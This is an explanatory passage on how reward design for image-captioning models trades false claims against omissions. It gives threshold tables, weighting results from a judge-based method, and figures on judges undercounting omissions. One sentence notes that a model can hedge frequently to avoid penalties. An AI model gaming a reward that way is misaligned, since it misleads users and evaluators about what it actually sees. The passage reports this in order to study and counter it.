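The credit given for coverage should depend on what the description is for. If a false claim does harm $f$ and an omission does harm $m$, an object is worth mentioning when the probability that it is present is above $f/(f+m)$. The table uses made-up harms for a detail with a 70% chance of being true.

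| Use | Detail | Harm if false | Harm if omitted | Threshold | Mention it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a blind person cross a road | An approaching car | 1 | 9 | 10% | Yes |
| Product caption | A leather strap | 9 | 1 | 90% | No |

A false warning about a car makes a pedestrian wait briefly, but a missing one could be fatal. Leaving out a strap's material does little harm because a shopper can usually see the strap in the photograph, but falsely calling it leather could mislead someone into buying the product.

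The balance also changes within each use. A blind person who asks which of two bottles contains their medicine is better served by "I can't tell" than by a guess. They also can't look at the picture to catch a false claim or notice an omission. In a description of a second-hand product, leaving out a crack may be worse than wrongly mentioning one. A fixed reward, such as SCAPO's equal credit and penalty, can't suit all these cases.

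These thresholds also assume that the model's confidence is accurate, but Lee found that it only roughly indicated which of the dropped objects were real. A hedge such as "there may be a car on the left" can help when the model is unsure. But SCAPO's label matching treats a hedge the same as a plain claim, and other methods discourage frequent hedging because a model can use it to avoid penalties.

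*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) shows how developers can adjust the balance between coverage and accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro compares the model's caption with a reference caption, checks each difference against the image, and records false claims and omissions. The reward gives more weight to errors that Gemini rates as more severe. The table shows the average number of errors per image for three sets of weights, and the total harm if one kind of error counts three times as much as the other.

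| Weights, mild to severe | False claims | Omissions | Total, false claims count triple | Total, omissions count triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 | 7.03 | 3.65 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 | 5.56 | 3.88 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 | 4.88 | 4.08 |

The strongest weighting gives the lowest total of false claims and omissions, so it is best if the two are equally harmful. Equal weighting becomes better only when an omission is more than about twice as harmful as a false claim.

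Omissions are harder to count than false claims, which can distort this choice. When Gemini judged the same captions without a human-written reference, it found 0.44 omissions per image, compared with 0.80 with the reference. Gemini and GPT-5.2 also agreed less about omissions than about false claims. The correlation between their judgments was 0.33 for omissions and 0.54 for false claims. A judge that misses omissions will make a cautious model look better than it is, and the omissions it misses may include facts that a particular reader needs.
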